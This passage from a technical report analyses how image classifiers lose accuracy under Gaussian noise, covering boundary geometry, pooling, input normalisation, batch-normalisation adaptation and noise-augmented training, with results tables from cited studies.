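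Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than a flat boundary would imply. The published comparison shows medians for groups of 50 images, which hides much of the variation between individual images. The search also gives only an upper limit on the true distance, because it may have missed a closer error.

Ford and colleagues give details for a few individual images:

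| Image | σ | Error rate in noise | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.21%, all "frog" | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | About 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, a panda | 0.08 | 0.1%, all "miniature poodle" | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The second prediction was calculated for this report from the error rate. The first appears to contain a misprint, because an error rate of 0.21% gives a distance of 0.115, while a distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%. Either way, the formula puts the boundary at roughly the right distance, although typical noise moved these images between 2 and 31 units.

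The second image also provides a more direct check. A typical noisy copy was about 2.8 from the original, but the average of many mislabelled copies was only 0.33 away. Averaging the mislabelled copies cancels the random parts of the noise and leaves their shared shift towards the boundary.

A second test used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for error regions of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A network that makes errors in noise must therefore also have errors very close to its noisy images. The median distance to an error equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ) only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest error to each of 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and the median distances were close to this limit for all five networks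 they tested.

MNIST was again an exception. An adversarially trained network resisted small changes better than an ordinary network, but at σ = 0.3 it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which the network first turns each pixel nearly black or white. Changes too small to cross the threshold then have no effect, but larger noise flips pixels, so a network like this can have a large margin and still do badly in noise.

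Franceschi and colleagues extended the tests to other kinds of noise, from sparse noise that mainly affects a few pixels to uniform noise on every pixel. On 200 ImageNet photographs, one formula based on the distance to the boundary accurately predicted VGG-19's tolerance to noise across this range. It also correctly predicted that most pictures would keep their label when stored with as few as 3 bits.

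*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also supports a flat boundary. It treats the harmful directions around an image as a cap that a plane cuts from a sphere, which is what a flat boundary implies. Accuracy should then drop suddenly at the edge of the cap as a perturbation turns from a random direction towards the worst one. Most images showed this sharp drop. A small group close to the boundary changed more gradually and was vulnerable even to random perturbations, much like the group with the smallest margin in the three-group example.

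### Curved boundaries

Even a slight curve can matter, because noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once. Let κ₁, κ₂ and so on be the curvatures of the boundary in the n − 1 directions parallel to it, counted as positive where the boundary bends round the image and negative where it bends away. A curvature of κ corresponds to a circle of radius 1/κ. On average, noise then changes the effective margin from d to about

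d − ½σ²(κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ₋₁).

For the CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.23, if every curvature is 0.005, the effective margin at σ = 0.1 falls by 0.077 and the error rate rises from 1% to 6%. This happens even though the boundary is then part of a sphere with a radius of 200, which looks almost flat over the 5.54 that the noise moves the image. If every curvature were −0.005, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. When positive and negative curvatures cancel, the flat formula holds.

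The proof by Fawzi and colleagues allows for the worst case, so its condition is very strict. For a single random direction in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 750,000 times the margin. From two-dimensional slices through real boundaries, they judged the condition plausible when an adversary may choose among at least a thousandth of all directions. The proof therefore does not guarantee the formula's success with fully random noise.

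Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary curvature directly on CIFAR-10 networks with a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Curvature was smaller in random groups of directions than in the directions where the boundary is closest. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, which would make noise somewhat less harmful than the flat formula predicts.

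Distance measurements by Paiton and colleagues nevertheless rule out exactly flat boundaries. Starting from each of 100 correctly labelled test images, they looked for the closest boundary, then repeatedly looked for the next closest in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. With ten classes and flat boundaries, they could have found at most nine such directions, because any direction at right angles to all nine would run parallel to every boundary. They found boundaries in 50 directions, and the distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next.

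This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' results if the strong curvature is confined to relatively few directions. Fifty directions out of 3,072 receive only 1.6% of the variance of independent noise. Noise concentrated in the strongly curved directions could reduce accuracy far more, and the flat formula would be least reliable for that kind of noise.

### More than two classes

With two classes and a flat boundary, accuracy falls towards 50% as σ grows, because half of all noise draws point towards the boundary. With ten classes, noise can push an image across any of nine boundaries. Adding up the nine error rates would count some errors more than once, since one noise draw can push the image across several boundaries. Han and colleagues avoid this by using a nine-dimensional normal distribution whose correlations depend on the angles between the boundaries.

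The next table applies their formula to an image at the same distance d from all nine boundaries. The classifier is linear, and its weight vectors for different classes have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

| d/σ | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 88% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 25% |
| Approaching 0 | 50% | 10% |

The ten-class curve falls faster than the two-class curve and ends lower. Real images usually have one or two wrong classes much closer than the others, so their curves start out more like the two-class curve. Under extremely strong noise, the predicted label no longer depends on the image, so accuracy on a balanced ten-class test is 10%.

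The panda in Ford and colleagues' test shows why the nearest class matters. Its boundary with "miniature poodle" was about 0.19 away, but a search over all classes found an error 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the indri boundary were flat, the network would mislabel 38% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08, compared with the 0.1% it labelled as poodles.

For real networks, Han and colleagues replace the curved boundaries with flat approximations. On a CIFAR-10 network, their estimates closely matched results from 10,000 noisy copies of each image at small σ, but became less accurate as σ grew. The estimates stayed accurate up to higher noise levels for networks trained with a penalty that made them smoother.

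### Clipping

The formula also assumes that noise can move a pixel equally far up or down. Clipping breaks this assumption, and the resulting shift in brightness can reduce or increase the effective margin.

Consider a classifier that reads only 600 black background pixels, with weights of equal size, and an image with a margin of 0.23. If all the weights have the same sign, the brightening from clipping at σ = 0.1 adds up to a shift of 0.98 along u. If that shift is towards the boundary, the classifier gets practically every noisy copy wrong. If half of the weights are positive and half negative, the shifts cancel and only the weaker random part remains, so the error rate falls from 1% without clipping to about 0.003% with it.

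Pixel limits clip noise in photographs too, and they also restrict which points on the boundary are valid images. Paiton and colleagues counted a boundary point only if every pixel was between 0 and 1. For the ordinarily trained network, up to 60% of the directions they sampled failed this test in some cases. The nearest point on the boundary can therefore be an image that no camera could record, so a margin calculated without pixel limits may be smaller than the shortest change that is physically possible.

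## How filters, pooling and normalisation pass noise on

An image's margin depends on how each layer of the network changes the picture and the noise in it. Some layers reduce noise by averaging, while others amplify it or turn random errors into a steady shift that later averaging can't remove.

### Noise in a weighted sum

The first layer of an image classifier consists of filters. At each position in the picture, a filter outputs a weighted sum of the pixels under it. As in the margin calculation, independent noise in the pixels gives a sum with weights w₁ to wₖ a noise variance of

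σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²).

A filter's noise gain is the sum of its squared weights. A filter that averages k pixels has k weights of 1/k, so its gain is k × 1/k² = 1/k. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has a gain of 2, so it increases the noise.

A filter's noise gain matters only relative to its response to the picture, because dividing all the weights by 10 shrinks both equally. Suppose brightness jumps by h at a vertical edge. Subtracting two neighbouring pixels gives h, with noise of 1.41σ. A 7 by 7 filter can average the 21 pixels in the three columns on each side of its centre and subtract the two averages. This also gives h, but with noise of only σ√(2/21) = 0.31σ. The larger filter is much better on a long, straight edge, but it blurs details narrower than itself.

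Filters also make the noise in neighbouring outputs correlated. Many networks move the filter two pixels at a time, so neighbouring positions of a 7 by 7 filter share 35 of their 49 pixels. If the filter takes an average, the correlation is 35/49 = 0.71. Averaging a 2 by 2 block of these outputs reduces the noise variance by only 27%, compared with 75% for independent noise.

After the filter, most convolutional networks set negative values to zero. When the input is noisy, this raises the average value of a feature that should be 0, just as clipping brightens a black background.

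### Larger filters and smaller pictures

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove that the noise gain of a k by k filter is at most C/k², where C doesn't depend on k. They assume that the filter responds to a pattern of spatial frequency r, meaning one whose brightness alternates at that rate, with a strength of at most

(1 + βkr)^(−1−δ), for some positive β and δ.

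A smoothing filter of width k passes slow changes in brightness and suppresses fast ones. It lets through only a disc of low frequencies with a radius of about 1/k, and the area of that disc is proportional to 1/k². Independent noise has equal power at every frequency, so the noise variance that remains is proportional to the disc's area, and doubling the filter's width cuts it to a quarter.

A second theorem covers shrinking. If software smooths a picture with a filter about s pixels wide and then shrinks it by a factor of s, the noise variance per remaining pixel is at most C′/s². Shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels gives s = 1.71 and leaves about 34% of the variance. The theorem applies to noise already in the picture, such as camera noise, but not to noise an experimenter adds after shrinking, because the filter never averages that noise.

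Kim and colleagues checked the frequency assumption on simple averaging and Gaussian blur filters, which smooth the image. A trained first layer can also contain edge filters, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which don't satisfy the assumption. The first layer of a vision transformer need not smooth at all. ViT-B/16, the medium-sized "base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns the 768 numbers in each patch into 768 features, so it can keep all the information in the patch, including the noise. ViT-B/32 compresses the 3,072 numbers in each patch into 768 features, which can remove noise but also fine detail.

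### Noise tests on 1,174 models

To compare designs, Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 trained models from timm, an open library, on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. They drew σ at random between 0.2 and 0.44, from just above severity 3 of ImageNet-C to beyond severity 5. Training included Gaussian noise only if a model's original developers had added it.

They ranked the models by accuracy on clean and noisy pictures and subtracted the clean rank from the noisy one. A rank difference of −375 means that a model climbed 375 places. The reasoning is that if accuracy falls in a straight line as noise grows, a model overtakes a more accurate rival once

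noise level = (difference in clean accuracy) ÷ (difference in slope).

Models with flatter lines therefore gain places. Real accuracy curves are S-shaped, so the straight line is only a local approximation.

The table shows some of the results for ViT-B. ImageNet-21k is a larger edition of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Patch width, resolution | Pretraining | Clean | With noise | Points lost | Rank difference |
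|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 224 | ImageNet | 79.15% | 62.21% | 16.9 | −375 |
| 16, 384 | ImageNet | 81.10% | 60.23% | 20.9 | −152 |
| 32, 224 | ImageNet | 74.90% | 58.44% | 16.5 | −506 |
| 32, 384 | ImageNet | 78.75% | 59.65% | 19.1 | −354 |
| 8, 224 | ImageNet-21k | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.3 | −27 |
| 16, 224 | ImageNet-21k | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 | −65 |
| 32, 224 | ImageNet-21k | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.4 | −327 |

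The main comparison supports the finding on resolution. It includes 12 pairs of models that differ only in resolution, with one model at 224 or 256 pixels and the other at 384. The lower-resolution version lost fewer points in all 12 pairs and was more accurate on noisy pictures in nine. The gap was widest for the smallest model, ViT-Tiny, which scored 40.3% with noise at 224 pixels and 30.5% at 384.

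The evidence for larger patches is much weaker. In seven pairs of models that differ only in patch width (16 or 32 pixels), the one with larger patches was always less accurate on noisy pictures. It lost fewer points than the other model in four pairs, with a difference of at most 1.8 points, and more in the other three. Without ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/32 had a rank difference of −506 at 224 pixels, 131 places better than ViT-B/16, but the accuracy gap between them only narrowed from 4.25 to 3.77 points. ViT-B/32 started in 1,075th place, so it had more room to rise in the ranking.

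Rank difference also hides the effect of model size. In the series pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with 16-pixel patches and a resolution of 224 pixels, noise lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points for the tiny model, 19 for the small, 13 for the base and 9 for the large. Their rank differences were −111, −165, −65 and −86, which don't change steadily with model size. Measured in percentage points, model size matters more than patch size and resolution, although Kim and colleagues concluded that it matters significantly less. They recommend the ViT-B/32 in the table's last row as an example of a good choice, but it scored 65.3% with noise, while the model with 8-pixel patches in the same series scored 73.5%.

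Their controlled experiments provide better evidence for large filters. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on five smaller collections of photographs, changing only the size of the first filter or the resolution, and tested them on noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. Larger filters and lower resolutions both improved accuracy on noisy pictures. Enlarging a ResNet's filter differs from enlarging a vision transformer's patches, because the filter still slides across the picture in small, overlapping steps, while doubling the patch width cuts the number of patches from 196 to 49 at 224 pixels.

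### Average and maximum pooling

A pooling layer replaces each small block of values with one number, usually their average or their maximum. If four pixels should all be 0.50 but noise changes them to 0.62, 0.45, 0.53 and 0.40, their average is still 0.50 but their maximum is 0.62. Averaging lets positive and negative errors cancel, while taking the maximum keeps the largest positive error.

For two values a and b, the size of this bias follows from a simple identity:

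max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The maximum of two values a and b equals their average plus |a − b|/2. If both have the same true value and independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then a − b has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and |a − b| averages 2σ/√π. Max pooling therefore gives a result that is too high by σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ on average. Average pooling adds no bias and reduces the noise variance from σ² to σ²/2.

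Kim and colleagues give figures for larger blocks whose true values are all equal. The table shows these figures in units of σ or σ².

| Values in block | Variance of the average | Bias of the maximum | Mean squared error of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 1.49 | 2.56 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 1.77 | 3.41 |
| 36 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 4.72 |

The large errors come mostly from the bias. Subtracting the squared bias from the mean squared error leaves a variance of 0.49σ² for four values and 0.23σ² for 36, so taking the maximum still reduces random variation in flat areas. It also raises all flat areas by about the same amount, a shift that did not occur in training on clean pictures.

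Kim and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the maximum of a block of k values is at most σ²(2 ln(2k) + 2), whatever the true values are. If one value is far above the rest, it remains the maximum despite the noise, so the bias disappears and the mean squared error is σ². These results assume independent noise, so they are only a rough guide to pooling after overlapping filters.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50 with three kinds of pooling near its input. In the table, "fixed position" means that the network keeps only the value at the same position in each block. All figures are test accuracies with noise, averaged over five training runs.

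| Photographs | Maximum | Fixed position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling did best on all five collections, though its lead on birds was smaller than the variation between runs. Keeping a value from a fixed position adds no bias, but it did no better than keeping the maximum on three of the five. Average pooling therefore seems to help more by cancelling noise than by avoiding bias. In ResNet-50-D, a variant with a modified first stage, it raised noisy accuracy on aircraft from 31.5% to 44.8%, while clean accuracy barely changed (68.8% and 69.6%).

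Kim and colleagues also compared four variants of ResNet-50. They attributed the different results mainly to pooling in later layers, but the number of filters in the first stage probably mattered more. Variants C and D have identical first stages, but D averages before it skips positions. On noisy pictures, D scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than C on four collections and 12.7 points higher on cars. Variant S skips positions as C does but has more filters in its first stage. It scored 5.5% on noisy aircraft, against 26.1% for C. The gap between C and S was larger than the gap between C and D on every collection except cars.

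### Input scaling and CLIP

Before a picture reaches the first layer, software rescales each colour value x to (x − m)/s, using a fixed mean m and scale s. Many vision transformers trained on labelled pictures use s = 0.5 for all three colours. CLIP, as released by OpenAI, uses 0.269 for red, 0.261 for green and 0.276 for blue. Dividing by s also scales the noise, so a σ of 0.1 becomes 0.2 when s = 0.5 and 0.38 in CLIP's green values.

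Kim and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that the network after rescaling has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If noise changes the pixels by a vector η, rescaling divides each part of η by its s, so the final output changes by at most

L × (length of η) ÷ (smallest s).

For the same L, the bound for CLIP is 0.5/0.2613 = 1.91 times as large as the bound for a network with s = 0.5.

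This bound limits the largest possible change but doesn't show how large the change from random noise usually is. L also need not be the same in both networks, because it depends on the trained weights. The first layer multiplies (x − m)/s by a weight w, so the pixel's effective weight is w/s. Halving both w and s leaves w/s unchanged, and adjusting a constant corrects for m. The network then gives the same output as before for every picture, clean or noisy, although its bound at fixed L has doubled. Scaling increases the picture's contrast by the same factor as the noise.

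A numerical check of the theorem can't settle the matter either. Kim and colleagues placed random linear maps of norm 3 after each set of constants and measured sensitivities close to the bounds, 6.0 for s = 0.5 and 11.2 for CLIP's scales. They kept the norm fixed, but training could change it.

In more telling experiments, they swapped the constants and then fine-tuned the networks (trained them further) on the five small collections. The table gives accuracy on noisy images of pets. The last column uses the constants common for ImageNet networks, with s between 0.224 and 0.229.

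| Pretrained network | CLIP's constants | s = 0.5 | ImageNet constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 54.0% | 75.6% | 51.4% |
| CLIP, trained by OpenAI | 70.2% | 77.3% | 58.4% |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 88.2% | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 91.9% | 92.6% | 92.0% |

Across all five collections, changing from CLIP's constants to s = 0.5 improved the accuracy of CLIP networks under noise by 3.5 to 21.6 points. The same change improved the accuracy of the two supervised networks in the table by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. The bound changes by a factor of 1.91 in both cases, so it can't explain why the CLIP networks gained so much more.

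Another possible explanation is that CLIP networks kept more of what they had learned in pretraining. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the size of its input, so at the same learning rate, smaller inputs change the pretrained weights less during fine-tuning. This would fit the clean results, which often improved as well. One CLIP network's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2% on clean aircraft images and from 49.7% to 69.5% on noisy ones. Testing this would require varying the learning rate and the scale separately.

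The evidence that CLIP networks are unusually vulnerable is mixed. Kim and colleagues compared four CLIP and four supervised versions of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. With noise, the CLIP versions all fell in rank and the supervised ones all rose. But the CLIP versions were still more accurate on noisy pictures, averaging 69.2% against 67.2%. Their average loss was 16.5 points, against 15.4 for the supervised versions. The clearest sign of weakness comes from a pair with nearly equal clean accuracy, in which the CLIP version fell from 85.3% to 67.1% and the supervised one from 85.1% to 74.5%. The two networks differ in training data and methods as well as in their constants.

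### How noise upsets batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks use between layers, rescales each feature z to

γ(z − μ)/√v + β,

where γ and β are learned. During training, μ and v are the mean and variance of the feature over the current batch of pictures. In use, the network applies averages of μ and v stored during training, and noise makes these values wrong.

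Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean pictures, and noise adds a variance of 3. Batch normalisation using the stored values then gives an output with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The network next sets negative values to zero. If the feature has a bell-shaped distribution, its average after this step is 0.8 instead of 0.4. Later layers receive inputs with the wrong mean and spread, and their own stored values don't correct either.

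Recomputing v on the noisy pictures gives 4, which restores the feature's standard deviation to 1. The part of the feature that comes from the picture now has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the part that comes from the noise has one of 0.87. Their ratio is the same as before, so recomputing v does not recover the lost information.

Wrong batch normalisation statistics may explain part of the large differences between networks in Preethi and colleagues' experiment on noisy Tamil characters. The standard versions of the four most accurate networks, ConvNeXt, Swin, VGG16 and SqueezeNet, have no batch normalisation, while the four least accurate, EfficientNet, RegNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, all use it. On ImageNet-C, however, VGG-19 did better with batch normalisation than without it, and SqueezeNet did worst of all.

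*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports a more controlled comparison using ResNet-50. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which calculates the mean and variance from each picture alone, lowered the network's average corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4. Keeping batch normalisation but recomputing its statistics on the damaged pictures lowered the error to 62.2.

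### What recomputing the statistics recovers

Recomputing the statistics requires no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged. Schneider and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, averaged over all kinds of damage and severities. All the families of networks they tested, 25 models in total, improved. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports that correcting the statistics improves robustness significantly. Much of the accuracy lost on damaged pictures therefore comes from mismatched statistics, and the features the network relies on are still partly there.

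Recomputing the normalisation statistics improves accuracy more for noise than for most other damage. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, did this for a WideResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer, using batches of 200 pictures from CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.9 points for the three kinds of noise, 14.4 for blur and 4.6 for weather. With Gaussian noise at severity 5, the adapted network scored 72.5%. CIFAR-10-C uses smaller σ values than ImageNet-C, so this figure doesn't show how the network would perform at σ = 0.38.

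Some methods also adjust γ and β. TENT, the best known, changes them a little after each batch to make the network's predictions more confident. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured a gain of 28.0 points on noise with TENT, only two points more than with recomputed statistics alone.

Networks trained on enough varied pictures may have nothing to gain. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101 networks that other researchers had pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The smaller network's corruption error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and the largest network's rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

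Recomputing the statistics can also reduce accuracy when there is little to correct. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment, it did so in 7 of 75 combinations of damage and severity. All seven were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. A batch of 200 pictures gives less precise statistics than the whole training set, so without a real shift the new values mostly add error.

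### Small, mixed and one-sided batches

With few pictures, the recomputed means and variances are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend them with the stored ones:

μ = (N × stored μ + n × new μ)/(N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of new pictures, and N is the number of pictures that the stored values count for. With N = 16, a single new picture gets a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, which was still enough to lower ResNet-50's average corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. Without any blending, they needed about eight pictures to beat the unadapted network, and most of the benefit arrived by 32. Guha Majumdar and Saha similarly found only a small advantage in larger batches. Over six kinds of damage, accuracy was 82.3% with batches of 32 and 83.6% with batches of 512, compared with 68.5% without adaptation.

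A camera that processes one picture at a time can keep a running average of normalisation statistics instead. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes MixNorm, which combines statistics from the current picture with a moving average over earlier ones. Schneider and colleagues confirmed that a running average over single pictures comes close to adapting on the full data set. The average responds slowly, though. If each picture has a weight of 5%, the average moves only halfway to its new value after 14 noisy pictures and 90% of the way after 45, so a burst of noise lasting a few frames would be over before the network adapted.

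Mixed batches cause a different problem. Suppose that half the pictures in a batch are clean, with a standard deviation of 1 in some feature, and half are noisy, with a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation is √2.5, or about 1.58. Dividing by it gives the clean pictures a standard deviation of 0.63 and the noisy ones 1.26, when both should be 1. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the kinds and severities of damage in ImageNet-C together, recomputing the normalisation statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A network with group normalisation had an error of 57.3%.

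Class imbalance can distort the batch statistics even when every picture has the same noise. If a feature is 1 for frogs and 0 for everything else, its mean in a batch of only frogs is 1, and subtracting that mean removes the evidence for "frog" from every picture. Video from a fixed camera could easily produce such batches, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify batch normalisation as the main obstacle to stable adaptation when batches are small, damage is mixed or classes are uneven. Networks with group or layer normalisation are more stable because they don't calculate statistics across pictures, but methods such as TENT can still fail on them. On pictures with severe Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation came to give every picture the same label. Doing so makes a network very certain of its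 answers without making them right. The researchers traced this failure to a few noisy pictures that caused very large updates. Their method leaves out many such pictures and favours weights that can change slightly with little effect.

*Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) addresses batches of 64 pictures that mix several kinds of damage, and reports about 5% higher accuracy than DeYO, an earlier method for difficult test streams. Such methods may be unnecessary for a camera with constant noise. All its pictures share the same shift, so the ordinary recomputed statistics already work well if the scenes vary.

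## Training on noisy images and removing noise beforehand

Recomputing normalisation statistics helps a network only after the noise has appeared. A developer who expects noise can prepare for it by training the network on noisy images or by adding a filter that removes the noise before images reach the network.

### Noise augmentation step by step

Noise augmentation changes only one part of ordinary training. For each batch of training images, the algorithm

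1. chooses a noise level σ for each image,
2. draws fresh Gaussian noise at that level, adds it to the image and usually clips the result,
3. calculates the network's error on the noisy images, using the original labels, and
4. adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

Because the noise is new each time, a network trained for 100 passes through the training set receives 100 different noisy versions of every picture.

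Developers differ mainly in how they choose σ. Ford and colleagues drew it at random between 0 and an upper limit for every image. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) added noise to half of each batch, using either a single σ or one from a short list. In *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021) trained on clean images and penalized the network when its probabilities for a noisy copy differed from those for the clean image. They report 4.2 to 18.4% better robustness to unfamiliar kinds of noise than with several rival training methods.

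### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

*Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that adding a little noise in training has nearly the same effect as training on clean data with a penalty on how much the output changes when the input changes.

Take a network with one output f(x), a target value y and the squared error (f(x) − y)². If the noise ε is small, the output becomes approximately

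f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Σ fᵢεᵢ + ½ ΣΣ fᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ,

where fᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to pixel i, and the second derivatives fᵢⱼ measure how those slopes change. Each εᵢ averages 0, each εᵢ² averages σ², and the product of two different draws averages 0. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives, apart from terms of order σ⁴,

average error ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² Σ fᵢ² + σ²(f(x) − y) Σ fᵢᵢ.

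The term σ² Σ fᵢ² is the penalty on sensitivity. The last term has no lower limit, so an algorithm that minimised this formula directly could fail badly. Bishop showed that training can omit this term. A sufficiently flexible network that minimises the squared error outputs the average target for each input, apart from a deviation of order σ². The difference f(x) − y then averages almost to zero over the targets, so the last term shrinks to order σ⁴. A developer can therefore minimise the ordinary error plus σ² Σ fᵢ² without adding noise.

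A linear function has zero second derivatives, so the result is exact at any σ. In the earlier example of plain grey pictures, class A has a brightness of 0.4 and class B has 0.6; suppose the output should be −1 for A and +1 for B. A network could calculate 10 × (top-left pixel − 0.5) or 10 × (average of all 784 pixels − 0.5), and both fit the clean pictures perfectly. At σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 × 10² = 1 for the single pixel but only 0.01 × 10²/784 ≈ 0.0013 for the average. Training with noise therefore favours the average, which also has the larger margin.

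Most classifiers minimise a different error, based on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis derive a similar result for their own penalty. For small σ, it averages

(σ²/2) Σ pₖ × (squared length of the gradient of log pₖ),

summed over the classes k, where pₖ is the probability of class k. If σ varies uniformly between 0 and σ_max, the factor σ²/2 becomes σ_max²/6.

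These formulas hold only when the noise is weak enough for a quadratic approximation of the network's output to work. Many of the experiments below use much stronger noise, so conclusions about them need separate evidence.

### Training at one noise level and testing at others

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images*, Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues (2017) made 21 versions each of the data sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). One version was the original, five had Gaussian noise of 10 to 50 grey levels, and five had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a share of the pixels black or white. The other ten were filtered copies of the noisy versions. They trained a separate network on each version and tested it on all 21, which gives 441 results per data set.

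The table shows accuracy on test images with the same noise as the training images ("same") and average accuracy over all 21 test versions ("all").

| Training noise | MNIST, same | MNIST, all | CIFAR-10, same | CIFAR-10, all | SVHN, same | SVHN, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 93.1% | 81.9% | 43.5% | 94.4% | 68.2% |
| σ ≈ 0.04 | 99.2% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 45.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
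| σ ≈ 0.08 | 98.8% | 91.0% | 77.3% | 49.5% | 92.8% | 73.7% |
| σ ≈ 0.12 | 99.0% | 94.3% | 73.1% | 50.7% | 90.2% | 74.4% |
| σ ≈ 0.16 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 69.9% | 51.8% | 88.5% | 75.6% |
| σ ≈ 0.20 | 98.6% | 93.6% | 66.1% | 51.2% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels | 97.9% | 97.1% | 69.0% | 56.9% | 91.9% | 83.4% |

Networks generally did best on the kind of images they had trained on. When a network is trained on images with the same noise, noise at σ ≈ 0.20 lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point on digits but by 16 points on CIFAR-10. Noise at this level evidently leaves nearly all the useful information in a digit intact.

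On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, every network trained on images with Gaussian noise had a higher average accuracy over all test versions than the network trained on clean images. On MNIST, the averages varied without a pattern, which may be due to chance differences between training runs.

The averages depend heavily on which test images are used. On CIFAR-10, even the weakest salt-and-pepper noise changes the images about as much, measured by mean squared error, as the strongest Gaussian noise. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise therefore have an advantage on the hardest versions of the test images, but their higher averages do not make them the best choice for a camera with Gaussian noise.

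### ImageNet networks trained on noise

Ford and colleagues trained several copies of Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. The column for training images shows each network's accuracy on noisy versions of its training images.

| σ | Clean test images | Noisy test images | Noisy training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% | 89.0% |
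| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% | 85.7% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% | 78.3% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 59.7% | 71.7% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% | 65.2% |

Training with even the heaviest noise lowered accuracy on clean images by only 3.5 points. Accuracy on noisy images fell much further, from 73.9% to 54.0%, although each network had been trained on the noise it was tested with.

The meaning of σ in these results is not entirely clear. Ford and colleagues describe it as the standard deviation in both training and testing, but they also say that their training noise varied between 0 and an upper limit. They report that a noise-trained Inception v3 scored 57% at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, where σ = 0.38. If that was the network trained at σ = 0.4, its 65.2% at slightly stronger noise is surprisingly high. The test noise may also have varied between 0 and the stated σ, in which case accuracy at a constant σ = 0.4 would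 be lower than 65.2%. A different scaling of the pixel values could also explain the discrepancy.

Comparing two networks on identical noise is a safer way to separate mismatch from lost information. On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, Ford and colleagues' ordinary Inception v3 scored 40.3% and the one trained with noise of σ = 0.4 scored 67.5%. Noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 35.6 points from 75.9% on clean images, and noise augmentation recovered 27.2 of those points, or 76%. Those 27.2 points were lost to mismatch, because a network of the same design reached the higher accuracy on the same noise.

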